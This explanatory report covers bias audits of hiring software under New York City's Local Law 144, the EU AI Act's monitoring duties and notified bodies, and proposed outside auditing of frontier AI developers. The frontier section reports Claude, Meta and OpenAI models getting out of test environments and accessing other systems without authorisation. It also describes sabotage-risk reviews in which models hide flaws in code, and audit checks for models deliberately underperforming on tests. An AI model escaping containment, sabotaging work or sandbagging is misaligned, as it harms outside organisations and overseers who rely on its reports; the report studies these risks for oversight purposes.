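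There are good reasons not to decide such cases on the ratio alone. A tool that selects 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men also has a ratio of 0.67. If both groups had a 50% chance of selection, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time. With 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, it would appear less than 1% of the time. Even a gap clearly not due to chance may have a legitimate cause, such as a requirement that delivery drivers hold a licence. A fixed limit could still usefully trigger an investigation, and Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law might set one, even if the number were arbitrary.

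### What the audit leaves out

The required impact ratios do not show whether a tool measures anything relevant to the job or predicts who would do it well. Given enough applicants, a tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to 1, and a tool that rejected the best applicants could too.

Audits need to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they can leave out disability, age and pregnancy. If video-interview software gave low scores to people with a speech impairment, an audit of only the required groups would not reveal it. Auditors may examine other groups, but almost none of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected did.

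Auditors can also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must give the reason and the group's numbers. This avoids misleading ratios based on a handful of people, but it often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the ratios.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing some of this information. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants gave no answer. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/140 and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to each published ratio for which they had the numbers, and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants who didn't answer are unlikely to all belong to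 one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is probably a better guide to how much the missing information matters.

The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The rules don't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Most employers rent their tools, so the vendor often holds the data and code that an auditor would need. As a city, New York can regulate local employers much more easily than a vendor based elsewhere.

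### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

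| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Candidate notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Employers that had published either document often put it in a footer or a list of legal disclaimers, where trained students struggled to recognise it. The emails turned up two more reports.

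The sample behind these counts leans towards professional jobs because the researchers drew it mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 (5%) had published an audit, but the compliance rate could not be calculated because nobody knew how many of the 267 had a covered tool. The rate would be 100% if only those 14 had one, but 10% if 140 did.

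Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. The employer might use no such software, might have decided that its software doesn't influence decisions enough to count, or might have commissioned an audit and withheld a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. That is an effect of the law, but it does not necessarily reduce discrimination, because the human recruiters who replace a tool may be more biased than it was, and nobody has to audit them.

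An employer with a poor result also has a reason not to publish it. A ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the penalty for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 a year at one violation a day. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

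The published results are consistent with this account. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, while auditors in the companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish. But in the later and larger collection, 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 independent ratios would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one.

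### Errors in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding those 116 audits, which appeared in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

An impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it shouldn't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate. For example, an auditor might exclude a small group from that choice but still report its ratio, which is above 1 if the group's rate is higher than the one chosen. These differences make ratios hard to compare between audits.

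The annual audits did not always provide new evidence. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the year before. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. Some employers or auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

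One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool failed anything. Local Law 144 does not define a pass, so the auditor decides what it means.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the city's system was ineffective. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

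DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had published the results. One company could account for several of these violations, and the Comptroller's staff did not prove them. Still, the gap is strong evidence that DCWP's review was superficial, especially as the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

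All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. DCWP keeps no public register of audits, and employers don't have to send it theirs. Its review could therefore have found flaws in published audits, but not employers that had failed to publish one.

The department relied on complaints to find missing audits. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, operators misdirected 75% of them. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP's website did not clearly explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, and the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about such tools.

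Better call handling would probably not have produced many more cases. If only a quarter of attempted complaints reached the department, the two it received would imply about eight attempts. Few people have anything specific to report, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

An auditor could meet all the city's independence requirements and still publish a miscalculated ratio, and DCWP would probably not notice. An employer that commissioned no audit faced even less risk of enforcement. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports face peer review and can lose their licences, and UKAS observes certifiers at work. Local Law 144 provides no such oversight of bias auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues list licensing or accreditation among the ideas future laws should consider.

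### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, a weak claim because the department had barely looked for any. It also said that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

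But the department declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducts them.

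The city has since gained more capacity to enforce the law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November advice to companies, lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among the department's priorities and recommends that companies inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms earn fees from worried clients, so WilmerHale may overstate the risk of enforcement, but the department does have a larger budget and staff.

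Evidence that employers have paid penalties for breaking Local Law 144 is harder to find. In its August 2026 review of the law, the Washington Legal Foundation mentions no penalty and no amendment to the audit requirement, and it warns employers that a lack of visible enforcement does not mean the risk is low. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own rules, which take effect in October 2027. They require employers to tell people about the tools but do not require a bias audit, although courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

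## The EU AI Act's monitoring duties and notified bodies

The European Union's AI Act also covers software that ranks job applicants. New York City puts its duties on the employer, but the Act divides its duties between the employer and the software's developer. Most of them last as long as the software is in use. The Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit checks and policing, but not refund agents.

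Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for hiring software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Who does what after launch

Suppose a software company sells a ranking tool to a retailer with shops in France. Once the rules apply, the two companies will have these duties:

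| Who | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life | 72 |
| Developer | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 73 |
| Developer | Correct a tool that breaks the rules | 20 |
| Developer | Keep the logs under its control | 19 |
| Retailer | Follow the developer's instructions for use | 26(1) |
| Retailer | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the tool | 26(2) |
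| Retailer | Monitor the tool, report risks and suspend its use if necessary | 26(5) |
| Retailer | Keep the logs under its control | 26(6) |
| Retailer | Tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work | 26(7) |

The developer's monitoring must follow a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the developer to collect data "actively and systematically", but sets no sample size, frequency or maximum error rate. The original Act would have required every developer to use the same template for the plan. The Omnibus made the template voluntary, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it, three months before the rules for hiring software begin.

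A developer that pools data from many employers can find faults that no single employer could, such as a small bias that affects all of them. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one retailer. That gap could be due to chance, but the same rates across 20 employers, with 2,000 men and 2,000 women, almost certainly could not. Pooling can also hide a problem at one employer, as it can in New York. The developer needs the employers' data, and Article 72 mentions only data that they "may" provide.

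The definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes deaths, injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool could count. The developer has up to 15 days to report an incident, and less in severe cases, according to the guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

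These deadlines only help if someone notices the incident, and rejected applicants rarely can. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. Authorities will get no warning about bias if developers don't look for it.

The retailer's human overseers face a similar problem. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications can reject a bad candidate but can't find a good one in 300th place. Reading a random sample of 30 low-ranked applications would help. If 10% of the low-ranked applications were wrongly ranked, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The recruiter also needs permission to act on what the sample shows. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists suspending the system among the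 retailer's duties, so someone has to be able to turn it off.

Logs allow later investigation, but the retailer may not keep them for long. The *Article 26 Checklist* from Klarvo, which sells compliance software, gives a minimum retention period of six months. An applicant who first suspects discrimination a year after applying may find that the retailer has deleted the logs.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

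Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. For some systems, a notified body, which is an outside assessor approved by a national authority, has to carry out the assessment or take part in it.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the routes in detail. In simplified form, and with the Omnibus changes, they are:

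| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, policing and the other uses in points 2–8 of Annex III | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, unless the developer fully applies approved standards and chooses to assess itself |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products in Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
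| AI in vehicles, machinery and other products in Annex I, Section B | Whoever the product's own law requires, outside the Act's procedures |

The ranking tool is in the first group, so its developer assesses it without a notified body. The developer then signs a declaration that the tool complies and adds the CE mark, the European sign of conformity. If a notified body assessed a system, its identification number appears next to the mark. An employer that sees a CE mark without a number is relying on the developer's own assessment.

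Recital 125 of the Act explains why the EU left most listed uses to self-assessment. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but hiring and education involve different risks, so lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants can't obtain a notified body's certificate even if it wants one, because notified bodies receive approval for particular codes in a list that the Omnibus added to the Act. The list has codes for biometric systems and regulated products but none for hiring software.

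Some developers also decide whether their system is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system for a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow task or doesn't materially influence decisions. Software that converts CVs to a standard format might be exempt, but a tool that ranks candidates almost certainly wouldn't be, because it influences who gets an interview. The developer has to document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask for that documentation.

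### What a notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the Act's own procedure for outside assessment, the notified body first assesses the developer's quality management system, the set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting AI systems. This includes the monitoring that Article 72 requires. The notified body also reviews the AI system's technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and examine the trained model if other checks can't establish whether the system complies with the Act.

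After launch, the notified body returns to audit the quality management system and can test the AI system again. Jacobs and colleagues consider this surveillance essential because an assessor can only see over time whether a company follows its own procedures and whether a changing system still meets the requirements. By contrast, the developer of a ranking tool checks its own quality system once under Annex VI, the self-assessment procedure, and no outsider checks it later.

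Either kind of developer needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the developer didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance. If the developer of a face-recognition system described monthly retraining in its original documents, it could retrain on that schedule without a new assessment. If it replaced the model with one it hadn't planned for and the change affected compliance, the notified body would have to assess the system again. The developer of the ranking tool would assess its own changes.

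Assessments of AI in regulated products used to have larger gaps. Jacobs and colleagues found that some product laws let an assessor approve a device without auditing the maker's quality system. The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have added the audit but, in some cases, dropped the assessment of the AI system itself. The final text requires both, along with surveillance after launch.

One gap they identified remains. Under the medical-device law, most custom-made devices don't need outside assessment, even if they are dangerous. The AI Act uses the requirement for outside assessment to decide which medical AI is high-risk, so its high-risk rules don't apply to AI in these devices.

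### Who checks the notified bodies

An assessor that wants to become a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority. Under Article 31, it must be competent and independent of the developers it assesses, and it can't consult for them. The authority may rely on a certificate from a national accreditor. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditors in Europe prefer to judge these assessors against ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. An assessor without accreditation has to give the authority other evidence that it qualifies, according to SpringLex's copy of the Act.

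The national authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is why these assessors are called notified bodies. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited and two months if it isn't. The national authority continues to monitor the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval. The Commission can also investigate if it has reason to doubt a body's competence, and can withdraw the approval if the national authority fails to act.

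Notified bodies are supervised more closely than New York's bias auditors, but the developer still chooses and pays them. The Omnibus makes an exception for a small group of systems, mainly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform. The Commission will arrange those assessments and can remove a notified body that does the work badly. The developer still pays, but can no longer replace a strict assessor with a lenient one.

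### Inspections by market surveillance authorities

Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that inspect systems already on the market, whether the developer or a notified body assessed them. They don't need the developer's consent to demand documents, order corrections or have a system withdrawn. They are the only outsiders who routinely have power over the ranking tool.

Most of these authorities are national. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for certain systems, including AI built into very large online platforms. If LinkedIn, which the EU classes as such a platform, ranked applicants for a retailer, the AI Office would supervise LinkedIn and a national authority would supervise the retailer.

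The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give it access to a system, and appoint outside auditors to help. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

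National equality bodies can obtain a developer's documents through the market surveillance authority. That could help an applicant who suspects discrimination but cannot see how the tool ranked other people.

### The law in December 2026

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for hiring software and other uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for product assessors to apply for approval under the AI Act |
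| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Developers and public authorities must bring older systems used by those authorities into line |

The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 formally began on 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus didn't postpone them. But it postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, and Article 111(2) exempts systems launched before the new dates. The developer of a ranking tool therefore probably has nothing to report under the Act yet.

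That exemption could last for years. If the developer launches its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new private employers without following the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off improvements, although few can leave AI software unchanged for long.

The EU moved the dates because the preparations were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule one week before the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still described the harmonised standards as delayed. These European technical standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones, and a developer that follows them is legally presumed to comply. A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace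 the assessment.

The delay also affects demand for notified bodies, because without harmonised standards or an official substitute, a developer of face-recognition software can't assess its own product and has to find a notified body. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish a list of the approved bodies and what each may assess. The large number of notified bodies Europe already has for medical devices and other products is a poor guide to how many can assess biometric AI. Existing bodies that have proved their independence and competence may assess AI in the products they already cover before they get separate approval under the Act.

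### The dispute over self-assessment

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Notified Bodies* warned of a bottleneck because few notified bodies were likely to be ready. Nemko sells compliance services, so it benefits from this concern, but the arithmetic supports it. If 20 bodies could each assess 50 systems a year, they would need five years to assess 5,000. Such a backlog would delay useful tools, and small developers would probably find the fees hardest to pay.

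The burden of compliance also influenced the Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council wrote that this burden had proved heavier than expected, and they confirmed that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave more time. Compulsory outside assessment of hiring software would add to those demands.

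The first argument against self-assessment is that the developer has a conflict of interest. A developer that finds bias in its tool for ranking applicants has to delay the launch and pay for repairs, but if it misses the bias, rejected applicants suffer most of the harm. Jacobs and colleagues add that a single internal check is poorly suited to AI because a system's behaviour can change after launch. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would have more assessors to accredit if the EU required more outside assessment, though they write that their views are their own.

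They also report that other scholars object to notified bodies because these are private companies under contract to the developers they assess. Sending the ranking tool to a notified body would therefore reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. The case for later checks is more convincing than the case for an outside assessment before every launch, because occasional outside audits of tools in use would need fewer assessors and could find bias that appeared only after employers started using the tools. Market surveillance authorities could do these audits if governments gave them enough staff.

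### What an outside monitoring firm can do

An assurance firm can do much of the practical work under the Act. For the developer, it could combine results from many employers, test them for bias and draft the monitoring plan. For the retailer, it could store logs, send alerts and read a random sample of low-ranked applications. It could also collect the evidence for an incident report.

The legal duties stay with its clients. The developer remains responsible for the conformity assessment, the declaration, the incident reports and any repairs. The retailer must ensure that its overseers are competent and can suspend the tool, even if it hires them from outside. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes employers who wrongly assume that compliance is "the vendor's job".

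A retailer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants turns it into a high-risk system and legally becomes its developer, with the developer's duties. The original developer normally has to help by supplying documents and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The retailer should therefore read those terms first.

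The monitoring firm may also have a duty of its own. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies tools or services used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the developer on the information, technical access and help it will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. If the developer of the ranking tool builds an outside firm's bias monitor into its product, the contract could require the firm to disclose how many biased rankings the monitor misses.

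## Outside assessment of the largest AI developers

A tool that ranks job applicants has one purpose, and an auditor can check its rankings against records of real applicants. The model inside the tool may also write software, answer medical questions and run a retailer's refund agent. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. A fault in one of their models can spread to thousands of products, and the businesses selling them usually can't inspect the model.

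*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a plan for outside checks on the largest AI developers. Its more than 40 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models, and of AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1. All three would probably gain work if developers adopted the plan.

### Why testing the public product is not enough

A frontier developer runs many systems at once. Besides its public chatbot, it may have unreleased models, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An accurate audit of the chatbot can therefore miss the company's riskiest system. If one of a developer's 20 systems is dangerous, an auditor who examines two at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

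The largest developers' AI systems can change even when the model stays the same. A developer may also send some users to a different model, so an auditor's test results may not apply to the service the public uses.

The auditor has to examine a model together with the filters, permissions and monitoring around it. A model that behaves well in a chat window may cause harm once engineers connect it to a series of tools and let it work for hours, while strong controls can keep a risky model fairly safe.

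AI models can cause harm before a company releases them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments. Monitoring customers' conversations would not have caught these incidents, because they happened during testing.

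Much of the evidence about such systems is secret, often for good reason. A developer doesn't want competitors to learn how it trains its models, or thieves to learn how it stores them. Auditors also keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments that protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one with software from OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

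Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. For example, if a developer's records don't account for a large share of its chips' work, the developer may be training a model it hasn't mentioned to the auditor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They measure how confident an auditor can be, so an auditor could reach a high level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are bad.

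| Level | Typical length | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus selected documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Other systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | The company's test results are repeatable, and it followed its release rules | Faults in anything outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
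| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced visits by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

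At level 1, the auditor runs private tests on a system, with its safety filters on and off, and interviews a few key staff. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The findings apply to that system alone and go out of date quickly.

A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described and reported the bad results along with the good. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and deployed models to check that they are the same, and looks for signs that the model deliberately does badly on tests. Interviews with staff in different departments can reveal whether they follow the written rules when a release is late.

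These two levels are suited to finding mistakes and carelessness. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to provide is less likely to detect a lie. Level 3 therefore lets the auditor examine any system or decision, and at level 4 the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. The plan compares level 4 with the checks in arms-control treaties and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

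The plan roughly estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, it described level 1 as feasible and projected that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. It projected that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

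A scale like this would help readers interpret the claim that an "independent auditor" has examined a model, which could mean three weeks of tests or three years of full access. But the levels are a proposal. Nobody has shown how many more faults a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit, and an unskilled auditor could spend months at a company and learn little.

### Keeping a result up to date

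*Frontier AI Auditing* would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes:

- **Once or twice a year:** the company's management, safety culture and security arrangements.
- **After an event:** training runs, releases and serious incidents.
- **Continuously, with software:** the behaviour of live systems, their settings and patterns of use.

The continuous checks matter most for live use. If a developer makes significant changes to a system at random times, once a month on average, the chance of six months without one is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. If an auditor came only twice a year, each report would almost always be out of date before the next audit.

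Under the plan, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of these changed, the certificate would lose its full status until an auditor had reviewed the change. The developer would warn the auditor of changes in advance, and monitoring software would look for unreported ones.

Someone still has to decide which changes should trigger a review. Auditors could not keep up with a review for every edit to a model's instructions, but if only a new model triggered one, the developer could relax a filter without losing its certificate. Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an error has to be before it matters. According to the plan, frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

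### Independence and payment

An assessor paid by the frontier developer it assesses has a reason to please that developer. Assessors also need the developer's permission to examine its next model, even if they are funded by charitable grants. Developers negotiate most contracts case by case and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several safeguards:

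- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit.
- Audit firms shouldn't depend heavily on one client or sell consulting services alongside their audits.
- People should wait for a period before moving between a developer and its auditor.
- Auditors should disclose their financial ties.
- Fees should not depend on the result.

Some of these rules would be hard to follow today. Other industries typically cap a firm's income from any one client at 10% or 15% of its fees, but a firm that audits only frontier developers has few possible clients. Specialist safety testing probably employs only a few hundred people, and many experts have worked for a developer or hold its shares. The plan would therefore let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work under a lead auditor without such ties.

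It also warns that audits could become "rubber stamping" if developers keep choosing and paying their auditors. The alternatives it lists include payment by insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. It doesn't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best, but it would require outside payment from level 3 up. It calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

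A levy to fund audits need not be large. If ten developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, and each had two $1 million audits a year, a levy of 0.02% of revenue would cover the $20 million total. But the levy would do little for auditors' independence if each developer could still pick its auditor.

The plan also recommends a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could set standards, inspect completed audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Peer review provides some of this oversight for accountants who sign SOC 2 reports, but auditors of frontier AI developers have no equivalent.

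### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acts on its own to undermine the people it works for, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes.

METR examined Anthropic's method and its evidence about the models, including test results, information about how people could use the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. METR also published an analysis after reading an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers would otherwise have only the company's word for what it had removed.

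*Frontier AI Auditing* cites METR's analysis as an example of work at level 1. Its short account of the review mentions no disagreement between METR and Anthropic, so it gives little idea of how critical METR was. METR staff also helped write the plan.

The evidence in that account consists of documents and test results, not observations of the safeguards in live use. METR could judge from a description whether a monitoring system ought to work, but to find out whether it did, a reviewer would have to check a sample of real alerts, how quickly staff responded to them, and some of the activity that raised no alert.

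OpenAI has also used outside reviewers for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The reviewers criticised drafts of the model's risk assessment and recommended changes. This kind of review can improve a company's decisions before release, but it doesn't show what people do with the model afterwards.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

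1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
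4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer applies to models in live use as well as in training, so the accord covers monitoring after release. But the outside assessor only has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer plans to have staff read 1% of the conversations that its software flags as dangerous. An assessor could confirm that they read 1% without judging whether 1% is enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can have the same weakness when a supplier chooses a poor measure of its own performance.

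A board committee can help because it hears from the assessor directly, so managers can't quietly ignore a bad report. The committee's power depends on who controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds a majority of the company's shareholder votes and can replace its directors. The four layers also don't require a company to publish the assessor's findings or send them to the government.

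The accord creates no legal duties, though its text says that laws based on these measures may eventually make sense. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

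### Who counts as an independent assessor

The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out the outside assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and customers would struggle to see the difference. For example, a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls or agree to a scope that leaves out its largest risks.

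Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if developers had to use accredited firms. But the gap is visible in the accord's wording. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who is outside the assurance industry, makes a similar point, writing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

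Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the assessors' work. She accepts that accountants and technical testers each lack some of the necessary skills.

There is a good case for leaving the terms open for now. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A rule written in September 2026 might require tests that are useless a year later. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

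Requiring accreditation could also have excluded small research groups with the right skills, and developers might have had to hire firms that are good at checking records but have never tested a dangerous model. The accord also needed the agreement of six companies, several of them direct rivals, and detailed terms could have delayed it for months. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

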